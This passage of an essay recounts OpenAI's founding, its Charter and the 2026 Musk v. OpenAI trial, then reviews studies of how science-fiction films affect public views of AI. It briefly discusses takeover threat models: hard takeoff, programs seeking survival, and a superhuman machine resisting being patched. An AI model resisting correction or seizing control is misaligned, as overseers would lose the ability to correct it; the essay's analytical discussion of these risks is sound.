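On 17 June 2014, about two months before he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter, Elon Musk told the business channel CNBC why he had invested in the AI companies DeepMind and Vicarious. Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than make a profit, according to Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*. He said there had been films about the danger, "like Terminator", and that people should try to "make sure the outcomes are good, not bad" (quoted in Fortune, 2017). Weiss's headline described Musk as "afraid" of a Terminator-like catastrophe, which is stronger than his remarks in the article.

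Musk gave his next warning on Friday 24 October 2014, when an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium asked him about AI, Silicon Republic reported. He guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, whose advisory board he had joined some months earlier, published more of his answer. He said he was increasingly inclined to want regulators to oversee AI, perhaps internationally, and then added, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He referred to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it "doesn't work out". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, he also said HAL 9000 would be like a puppy by comparison.

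Musk's demon story is closer to Wiener's enchanted broom than *The Terminator* is, because the summoner's mistake is believing he can stay in control. But a demon is evil before anyone summons it, so listeners could still imagine the hostile machine they knew from films. Musk did not explain how AI would do harm. Less than fourteen months later he was in the summoner's position himself, as co-chairman of an organisation that meant to build the first general AI.

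### Altman's two posts

In early 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely, but that it would probably leave some people alive, while a superhuman machine might not.

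Altman wrote that a machine could wipe people out without being "the inherently evil sci-fi version". More probably, it would not care about people either way and would do so while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that people need. He compared this to washing your hands, which you do without ill will towards the bacteria. The Singularity Institute had made much the same argument in 2010. Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

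He also drew on his time as a student in Stanford's AI lab. Most AI programs are built to maximize a score called a "fitness function", and he had learned there that they often do so in ways nobody predicted. He expected that somebody would one day tell a program to survive and reproduce. Even if nobody did, surviving would help a program reach many other goals.

Those programs are evidence that software can surprise its makers, as IBM's checkers player was for Wiener, but not that the surprise could kill anyone. Altman's argument for that danger depended on a machine far more capable than people, and he did not know when to expect one. He guessed that it was "still somewhat far away", but he found it hard to hold strong opinions about whether it would take ten years or a hundred. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that such a machine would be very dangerous and then feel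 sure that it was a long way off or would never come.

In his second post, Altman called for the United States and every other country to regulate AI in a way that would slow down the "bad guys" and speed up the good ones. The rules would have to cover both deliberate misuse of AI, such as wrecking financial markets, and the "accident" case, in which a machine acts unpredictably. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without disclosing how. Past a certain point, they might have to work on computers with no network connection, let outsiders review parts of the code, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. Altman was not very optimistic that these rules would stop anything except honest errors.

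Altman also proposed operating rules for the first superhuman machine. It must never harm humanity, directly or indirectly, a rule he identified as the zeroth law from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. It should detect other such machines under development but do nothing about them, and it should otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman had set aside science fiction's villain in his previous post, but here he borrowed its safety rule. The borrowing did little damage, since he admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of the rules. But it is hard to see why anybody would build a machine that followed them, since it could not cure a disease, and people would still have to deal with any dangerous rival machine it detected.

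Altman covered the benefits in a few lines near the end. He thought superhuman AI could solve many of humanity's serious problems and might even let people live on inside computers, but that the good outcome was "not the default case".

Altman put it more lightly that June, when Mike Curtis interviewed him at Airbnb's Open Air 2015 conference. He said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reprints the remark from Business Insider, along with Altman's suggestion that President Obama should spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety research. The line about great companies sounds like a joke, but it roughly matches what he wrote in the posts. The usual dual-use framing treats utopia and extinction as alternatives, whereas Altman describes people benefiting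 from AI before it wipes them out.

### The emails, the launch and the Charter

Altman had already written to Musk on 25 May 2015. He said he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked what Musk thought of Y Combinator starting "a Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through some sort of non-profit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their emails, which became public years later through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's website.

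In June Altman set out a plan to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". He thought a future in which many people had AI "seems the safest", and he wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". A board of five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when this was unclear. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Altman was also preparing a letter that called for regulation. He suggested holding it back until the project was under way, and Musk agreed to this and the rest of the plan.

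In those emails, the pairing of benefit and danger is mostly implied. Musk was more direct in April 2016, after Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had called his fears "hysterical". He wrote to an aide that history showed "a powerful technology is a double-edged sword" and that it would be foolish to assume AI had only one edge. As evidence, he cited a Microsoft chatbot that had recently turned "incredibly negative".

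OpenAI published its launch statement on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). Its main authors were Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director. They wrote that it was hard to fathom "how much human-level AI could benefit society", and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society "if built or used ...". The words "built or used" cover both loss of control and misuse.

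The statement is far milder than Altman's posts and does not mention extinction. Musk had told Altman three days earlier that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, which may explain the tone. The founders also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as quoted the next day in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The copy on OpenAI's website now lacks the word "safely", and Fortune (2026) found that by 2025 the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings no longer mentioned safety.

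In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter. Musk had left the board in February, but Altman still sent him a draft, and Musk replied that it sounded fine. In the Charter OpenAI promises to use its influence so that AGI is "used for the benefit of all", and to avoid "uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". That clause concerns misuse and the abuse of power, while loss of control comes under a separate heading on long-term safety, which commits OpenAI to the research needed to make AGI safe.

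A year later, when OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that AGI would be like a "hyper-effective company", with correspondingly large benefits and risks. They pointed out that real companies produce things people want, but also cut down rain forests and get children smoking. They worried about an AGI whose operator had given it the wrong goal, about malicious people who might subvert one, and about an economy that grew out of control without improving anyone's life. Their comparison makes the danger easy to picture without imagining a robot, but people have courts and regulators to control companies and no comparably tested way to control AGI.

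### The founders' argument

Taken together, these documents contain an argument that the founders did not set out in one place:

1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever any one group decides.
2. AGI could be extremely good or extremely bad for humanity.
3. It matters a great deal who builds it first.
4. Careful people should therefore try to build it first.

Wiener stated the first premise in 1948, but he did not conclude that he should build the machines himself. Even if the premise is true, it does not establish when AGI will arrive. A new competitor might bring AGI forward by several years, and researchers might have learned to control it in that time.

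The third premise is the weakest. The founders were mainly concerned with who would control AGI. They feared that Google, or Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, would gain too much power, and they proposed to prevent this by giving the technology to everybody. But it may matter who builds AGI first because some builders will test it more carefully than others. If carelessness is the main danger, a careful group that gives away its discoveries helps the careless builders it should worry about most.

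### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether OpenAI's open research would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor, just as most humans are good and can contain the bad ones. Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that the exchange assumed somebody could "use" a superhuman AI, as if it were a microwave. If Dr. Evil really could control the first superintelligence, he wrote, people should weep with joy, because that was more control than they had any right to expect.

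Alexander suggested thinking about Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral instead. Dr. Good tests an AI until confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, and he would win a fair race because he skips the testing. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair, with all the best researchers on Dr. Good's side. But publishing the designs lets the most careless person in the world set the pace for everyone, because Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on a superintelligence while Dr. Good is still testing.

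How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, many groups will have similar machines, and the machines can keep one another in check, as Altman hoped. Alexander, following Bostrom, feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from the level of a cow to far above the human level within weeks. He argued from evolution that the range of intelligence that makes a practical difference might be very narrow, so a machine could pass through it quickly. It took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons.

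The comparison is suggestive at best. People went from spears to nuclear weapons largely by writing things down and teaching their children, with little change in the brain. AI has since improved over years rather than weeks, and several companies have stayed close in capability, so progress has looked more like the slow case so far.

Alexander's other assumption, that control is difficult, has held up better. If Google's map program tells a driver to go over a cliff, Google can patch it. But a machine more powerful than its makers might resist being patched, as people would resist aliens who arrived to correct their genes.

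He also doubted that the danger OpenAI wanted to prevent was bad enough to justify the risk. He pointed out that Microsoft had once dominated computing before Apple and Google outdid it, and that governments could break up an AI monopoly. If a company's AI became strong enough to defeat the US military before anybody noticed, that would be a hard takeoff, in which case nobody should be giving the research away. This is a good argument against OpenAI's remedy, but it is less reassuring about the concentration of power, because it assumes that a government would want to restrain the company rather than work with it.

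The founders privately conceded the main point within weeks. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published emails sent Musk the essay. Sutskever agreed that in a hard takeoff, open publication would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that it would therefore "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. The "open" in the name meant that everyone should enjoy the fruits of AI, he wrote, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that Musk had known it planned to become less open.

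OpenAI's founders had never planned complete openness. In an email of 20 November 2015, also published in OpenAI (2024), Altman proposed that nobody should release technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity" without the board's consent. Yet the next month he told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. In his January email, Sutskever still favoured sharing everything for the time being, citing recruitment. OpenAI was franker with the public on an early mission page, where it said it expected to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private.

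### Who counts as careful

Keeping the science private answers Alexander's objection, but it leaves a few people in control of the technology, which is what the founders had feared. The founders faced this problem among themselves in 2017, when they thought they would need billions of dollars and were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and to have control at the start, though he said this would change quickly.

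On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create a dictatorship, and thought it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could do the same. They were also unsure of Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. In December 2018, after he had left, he wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis" (The Tech Emails Files restores the name from the trial exhibits).

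The founders argued that careful people should build AGI first, but their argument provides no way to identify those people. Four colleagues who had worked together for two years on avoiding a dictatorship could not agree on which of them to trust, and an outsider choosing between OpenAI and DeepMind had much less information than they did.

### Whether OpenAI sped up the race

Alexander had heard from people in the field that competition was intensifying, and he suspected that OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who no longer had time to move slowly. Critics of such ventures go further and say that each new entrant speeds up the race.

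OpenAI's emails give the critics considerable support. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. OpenAI says the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer, and the next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that without the best people in the world they would "get whipped by Deepmind". By July 2017 Sutskever thought OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year, and wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible.

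OpenAI would not necessarily make AGI arrive earlier. Google was already spending heavily, and a researcher who moves from one laboratory to another does not add to the total number of researchers. But OpenAI brought in new money and gave its rivals another competitor to beat. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk of another risk. If OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing, he said, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

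Anyone who accepts the argument can also use it to justify building AGI themselves. Legg had reasoned in much the same way before he helped to found DeepMind. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they did not want Google, DeepMind's owner, to build AGI first. In 2023 Musk, who had by then fallen out with OpenAI, started another competitor, xAI. These founders may all have been sincere, but the result was three companies competing to build AGI.

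The founders saw the danger. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018. In its Charter, published that April, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

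Few companies promise to help a rival win, and such a promise could ease some of the pressure near the end of a race to build AGI. But it has obvious gaps. OpenAI would judge for itself whether the other project was value-aligned, and its founders had started OpenAI because they distrusted the leading project. Nobody can reliably measure the chance of building AGI within two years. Until the promise took effect, OpenAI also had to stay "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it thought that advocating safety and good policy would not be enough. According to *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed*, the principles that OpenAI issued in 2026 omit the promise.

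The best defence of the founders is that researchers learn to make AI safe by working on the most advanced systems, as Legg had argued against Yudkowsky in 2008. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If he had been right, joining the race would have been well worth it, but researchers were still working on the problem in 2026.

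### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026 and produced sworn accounts of what the founders had wanted in 2015.

Musk testified on the first day. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he described a 2015 meeting at which Larry Page of Google predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk said that when he raised the risks, Page called him a "specieist", meaning somebody who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk told the court that this insult was the reason OpenAI existed.

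That account is probably too simple. Musk was recalling a private conversation eleven years later, in a lawsuit he wanted to win. He had also called AI the biggest existential threat in October 2014, before the meeting. In the 2015 emails, Altman proposes the project and nobody mentions the quarrel. But the emails do show that Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build AGI first, so the quarrel may well have been one of Musk's reasons for saying yes.

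Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, offered a less flattering explanation, implying that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. Musk's 2014 warnings fit either account, since they came a few months after Google bought DeepMind. The 2017 emails show that he wanted control, but someone who sincerely feared AGI might want that too. Altman testified that they had started OpenAI partly because they thought AGI could not be "under the control of any one person", however well-meaning. Altman's own plan of June 2015 is consistent with this, although it would have left the hardest decisions to five people.

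Musk also told the jury that he wanted a "Gene Roddenberry outcome", like *Star Trek*, rather than a James Cameron film like *The Terminator*. He had cited *The Terminator* on CNBC twelve years before, and now he added a hopeful example. This is weak evidence that films led him to found OpenAI, since he may have picked titles that the nine jurors would recognise. In their 2015 emails, he and Altman mention no films, and Altman's only comparison is to the Manhattan Project.

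Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not want the jury to hear much of this. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). She also remarked that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. When Musk kept returning to threats to all humanity, she told him that the jury had understood. "It's enough," she said, according to SFist. TechRadar reported that she also stopped his lawyer, Steven Molo, after he said that everyone could die as a result of AI.

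On 30 April the judge ruled that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Musk's expert witness on AI, could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had objected to that testimony. Their objection is a little odd given what Altman had written in 2015, but the jury could decide whether somebody had broken a promise without deciding whether AI was dangerous. Russell talked instead about discrimination, lost jobs and chatbot users who become psychotic. He also said that whichever company built AGI first would have a very large and growing advantage, and that pursuing AGI was in tension with keeping it safe, as *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* reports. The jury therefore still heard the charge that the founders had joined a dangerous race.

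In January the judge had said that a jury must decide whether Altman promised Musk, when they founded OpenAI, that it would never become a for-profit company (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says*, 2026). The jury did not decide that question, because on 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict the same day and dismissed the claims (Ortutay, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk called the decision "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

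## What studies have found about films and public opinion of AI

For more than a decade, social scientists have studied how films such as *The Terminator* affect the opinions of people who do not work on AI. Most of the effects they have measured are small or limited to part of the audience. Several surveys have even found that people who watch a lot of science fiction are more enthusiastic about new technology than people who don't.

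### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and grouped the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. People hope that AI will give them much longer lives, but fear losing their identity in the process, as might happen if they copied their minds into a computer. They hope for a life without work, but fear that nobody will need them. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then have no use for one another. They also hope that AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn against them.

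In each of Cave and Dihal's pairs, the hope and the fear differ mainly in who is in control. *The Terminator* fits the last pair fairly well, since the military builds Skynet for its own protection and then loses everything to it. The scheme resembles the dual-use framing, but extinction is not one of the four fears. The closest is the last, "uprising", which suggests rebels with a grievance. Wiener's bottle factory, which ruins its owner by following his instructions, does not clearly fit any of the four.

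Films may also contain a wider range of machines than their critics suggest. In a Hungarian review of the research, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, Pintér (2026) describes how Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues sorted 115 fictional AIs into humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. But Osawa's team chose the examples partly for variety, so the list does not show what a typical audience sees.

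In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) presented a nationally representative sample of people in the United Kingdom with eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. According to Pintér, respondents were most familiar with the narratives about automation and about AI surpassing human abilities. Only two of the eight, AI making life easier and AI making it longer, left respondents more excited than worried. When asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots.

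The survey is good evidence that common ideas about AI worry people in Britain. It is weaker evidence about the influence of films, because people also hear about automation from newspapers and employers. Even the quarter of respondents who thought AI meant robots might have been thinking of the robots in car factories.

### What comes to mind first

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. The question was open-ended, and people find it harder to think of a story unprompted than to recognise it on a list. Almost half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". Another 13% mentioned a danger, 11% science fiction and 9% a benefit. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa was named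 by 45 people, the Terminator or Skynet by 35, and HAL or *2001* by ten.

Only 56 people, about 3% of the sample, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. Only 1% mentioned both a film and danger, though one might expect more overlap if films frightened people by being easy to recall. Many answers were a single word, so someone who typed "Terminator" may have been frightened without saying so. Still, people who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as similar people who did not.

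An American study found film references at about the same rate. Karim Nader and colleagues, whose study Pintér summarises, used focus groups and an online survey to ask about AI in entertainment. When asked for one word to describe AI, 11% of people referred to a fictional one, such as HAL or the friendly robot R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. Most participants saw both good and bad in the AI of particular films and games, and they considered the television series *Black Mirror* the most realistic. Many thought that AI could replace human workers but could not feel emotions, although HAL tells Bowman it is afraid.

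Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger conducted 20 focus groups in Britain on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology, and 45 follow-up interviews. People often brought up science fiction, but frequently with irony or to criticise it, and they used it more to illustrate a view than as a source of facts. Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi. She said that by blaming films for the public's fears, they can dismiss objections to a technology without answering them. Her argument was about biotechnology, but Andreessen dismisses worries about AI in much the same way in his manifesto.

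### "Killer robots"

Campaigners against weapons that choose their own targets call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using a fear that comes from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in 2013 with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked everyone which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen from a list, half of them before the questions about weapons and half after. If a reminder of the films were enough to change people's minds, those asked about the films first should have been more hostile to the weapons.

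Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole, according to Young and Carpenter's summary for Good Authority, a political science website. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons. Their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first, but only among the most devoted viewers. Pintér adds that people who had watched frightening series such as the *Terminator* films were more likely to object than those who had watched hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

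Because Young and Carpenter controlled the order of the questions, the reminder probably strengthened devoted viewers' opposition. However, they did not choose who had watched the films, and people who already distrusted military machines may have enjoyed *The Terminator* more. The survey results do not distinguish these people from those whom the film persuaded.

When Young and Carpenter asked for reasons, most people gave moral or tactical objections, and few mentioned science fiction. Carpenter concluded in a separate article that the campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". That seems right for weapons, which exist to kill people and seem dangerous with little influence from films. It may be less true of a general-purpose AI system, because its danger is harder to picture and films might do more to shape how people imagine it.

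### Skynet next to a sentence

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of menacing film images, and it used the same 1,936 Americans. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read that AI could "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A second read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third read both sentences, in random order, and a fourth read neither.

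Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures people saw. One group saw an Amazon speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, another saw two real household robots, a third saw a Terminator with the Skynet logo and the villain Ultron from the *Avengers* films, and a fourth saw no pictures. Participants then rated their support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. Bingaman and colleagues averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means neither support nor opposition.

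The pictures alone made no significant difference. The sentences made a small one. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, a gap of 0.17 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups did not differ. Neither group differed significantly from the people who read no message, who averaged 2.50.

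People who read both sentences, which together come very close to the dual-use framing, had an average support of 2.55. The framing does not appear to have split them into enthusiasts and opponents, since their answers were slightly less spread out than those of people who read nothing. This evidence suggests that telling people AI could solve the world's problems or end humanity leaves their support for it roughly unchanged, though two sentences are a weak treatment and a long speech or a book might have more effect.

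The pictures did have some effect in combination with the words. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people needed a sentence to know what to conclude from a picture. The half-point gap somewhat overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each, which would typically differ by almost 0.3 points by chance alone. Even the people who saw Skynet and read about the end of humanity were, on average, slightly in favour of AI.

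Pintér concludes from this experiment that science-fiction films could fundamentally affect whether the public accepts AI, but the results don't support so strong a claim. Longer texts also seem to have modest effects. In a German experiment with 862 people, those who read a news-style article about the progress AI might bring trusted AI more than those who read one focused on the risks.

### Showing people a whole film

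In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed complete films, rather than still pictures, to 56 students, most of them women in their early twenties. They randomly assigned each student to one of two films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a man building a time machine and has no robots.

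Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a robot could do for old people, which is not very surprising because the film shows a robot doing this. The difference was a full point on a scale from 1 to 5, and it had hardly shrunk two weeks later. The students were not noticeably more willing to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points, but the true effect could be anything from a drop of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds.

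Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robot felt that it fitted better with their own lives, and those students were more willing to use one. But only the choice of film was random, so the later steps are correlations. A student who already liked robots may have paid more attention to what this one did.

The experiment also tested whether absorption makes a story more persuasive. Appel and colleagues asked the students how absorbed they had been, and the film's effects did not vary with reported absorption, but the sample was too small to settle the question. They also acknowledge that a film in which people suffer for creating a dangerous machine might have made students less favourable.

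Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini studied 128 engineering students who watched science fiction films and read an article about people and robots. Afterwards, nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic. Pintér points out that nobody knows what the students thought beforehand. Without that information, or a comparison group who watched something else, the figure is not evidence of the films' effect.

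The evidence is stronger for dystopian fiction in general. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce trust in politics, although critics had expected them to. Perhaps fiction changes what people consider justified more easily than what they expect to happen. If so, experiments that measure only support for a technology may miss fiction's influence.

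### Do science-fiction fans fear AI?

Researchers can't assign people a lifetime of films, so they test cultivation, the slow effect of long exposure, by comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. In 2015 Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed 1,541 American adults and found that those who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after allowing for differences such as age. Pintér describes the link as moderate. About 26% of the sample reported moderate or high fear.

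In the autumn of 2020, Brewer and colleagues resurveyed 1,205 of the 1,936 people in their original American sample to see whose opinions had changed since March. How much science fiction people watched did not predict whether they came to support AI more or less. Following technology news did predict a small rise in support, perhaps because the news at the time was mostly favourable. In a sample of 114 stories from major American outlets, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger out of control.

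Watching science fiction was linked to support for AI only in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, fans of science fiction supported AI more than people who never watched it. But among fans who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues, support was 1.77 on the scale from 0 to 4, against 2.65 among fans who did not. Brewer and colleagues suggest that frightening films make better conversation than reassuring ones. These combinations explained less than one extra percentage point of the differences in support between people, so their importance is easy to overstate. Later research has cited the study as showing that science-fiction viewing predicts support for AI, leaving out the condition about news.

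Other surveys have linked science fiction more directly to support for AI. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 survey of 1,035 Americans about programs that generate pictures. Respondents who watched more science fiction were more in favour of AI art, but also more likely to believe that the programs would take jobs. People can evidently support a technology and expect harm from it, so Liang and Lee's frightened viewers could also be supporters.

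The pattern extends to technologies that do not exist yet. In February 2024 the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults about copying human minds into computers and making other planets habitable. On a five-point scale, people who watched science fiction nearly every day scored almost a point higher in support for mind uploading than people who rarely watched it, and about half a point higher in support for making other planets habitable. Television has often made mind uploading look horrible, as in the *Black Mirror* episode where a man keeps uploaded minds as servants, but seeing a technology go wrong may still make it look possible and interesting.

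The same survey included a question about how immersed people felt in science fiction. More immersed viewers were more in favour of changing planets and more likely to think that people would manage it, as the absorption theory predicts. After adjustment for how much they watched, they were no more in favour of mind uploading. People who followed science news tended to support both technologies, and this link was stronger than the one between support and watching science fiction.

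*The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024) reviewed nine studies and concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the results above. The review's method probably explains part of the disagreement. It accepted only journal articles about the influence of negative stereotypes, which excluded an experiment with a friendly robot, and it left out conference papers, including *Scary Robots*. Pintér searched more widely and reached a better summary, that the influence of science fiction was neither simple nor all in one direction.

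### Why a link does not show that films caused the opinion

Brewer and colleagues reported that, by the autumn, predicted support for AI among people who regularly followed technology news was 2.30 for those who never watched science fiction and 2.89 for fans. This 0.59-point difference does not by itself show that the films increased support.

Suppose instead that films had no effect. Some people in the group had become curious about AI that spring, perhaps after buying a smart speaker, and would have scored 3.2 in the autumn whatever they watched. Everyone else would have scored 2.2. Curious people also tend to like science fiction, so suppose they made up 69% of the fans but only 10% of the people who never watched it. The fans' average would then be 0.69 × 3.2 + 0.31 × 2.2 = 2.89, and the others' would be 0.10 × 3.2 + 0.90 × 2.2 = 2.30, so the difference in curiosity would account for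 the whole gap.

These shares are invented, and real ones would probably be less extreme, so films might still account for part of the gap. Brewer and colleagues did more than most to guard against this problem by comparing people who had similar opinions in March and allowing for education, income, politics and how much people relied on technology in daily life. But they did not measure curiosity about AI, so they could not allow for it.

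Liang and Lee's anxious viewers may likewise have learned their fear from films, or they may have chosen films about something that already worried them. Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca found that Italians born between 1997 and 2003 were much more afraid of AI than older people. Sartori and Bocca attributed this partly to series such as *Black Mirror* and *Westworld*, but that generation differs from its parents in many other ways that could also explain the fear, including its job prospects.

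Bingaman and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly choosing which participants saw Skynet. Curious and anxious people were then about equally common in every group, so any difference between groups larger than chance would produce had to come from the pictures and sentences.

### Bad futures are easier to describe

Films may limit what people can imagine even when they do not change what people expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering, half of them before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025. The interviewers asked the students to describe a very bad future with AI and robots, then a very good one, and asked separately what they thought would really happen.

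More than half of the students said that the bad future was easier to imagine than the good one. One described everything in flames and people fighting robots, and added that this was probably from a film whose title he did not know. Another said, "Like the Matrix!" The students described good futures more briefly and vaguely, mentioning better hospitals, robots that washed the dishes, and houses that obeyed spoken commands. Only a few could draw on a hopeful film.

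Only two students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. The rest found some truth in it, but usually thought it was much exaggerated. The students tended to put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more hopeful about AI in reaction to the films, because the stories seemed so one-sided.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap and worry about its political consequences, because people who cannot describe a good future will struggle to demand one. They recommend exercises in which people agree on a future they want and then work out the steps towards it. Their evidence for the gap is good, at least among these students, but it is less clear that films caused it. Happiness is hard to describe at length with or without science fiction, and a question about the worst possible future can easily prompt an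 answer drawn from films.

The students' own accounts of whether science fiction influenced them are also unreliable. Eight of the 60 said that it had not, but seven of those eight brought it up unprompted during the interview. This mismatch suggests that people are poor judges of where their ideas come from, although Hughes and Kitzinger's focus groups show that talking about a film does not prove that it has changed anyone's mind.

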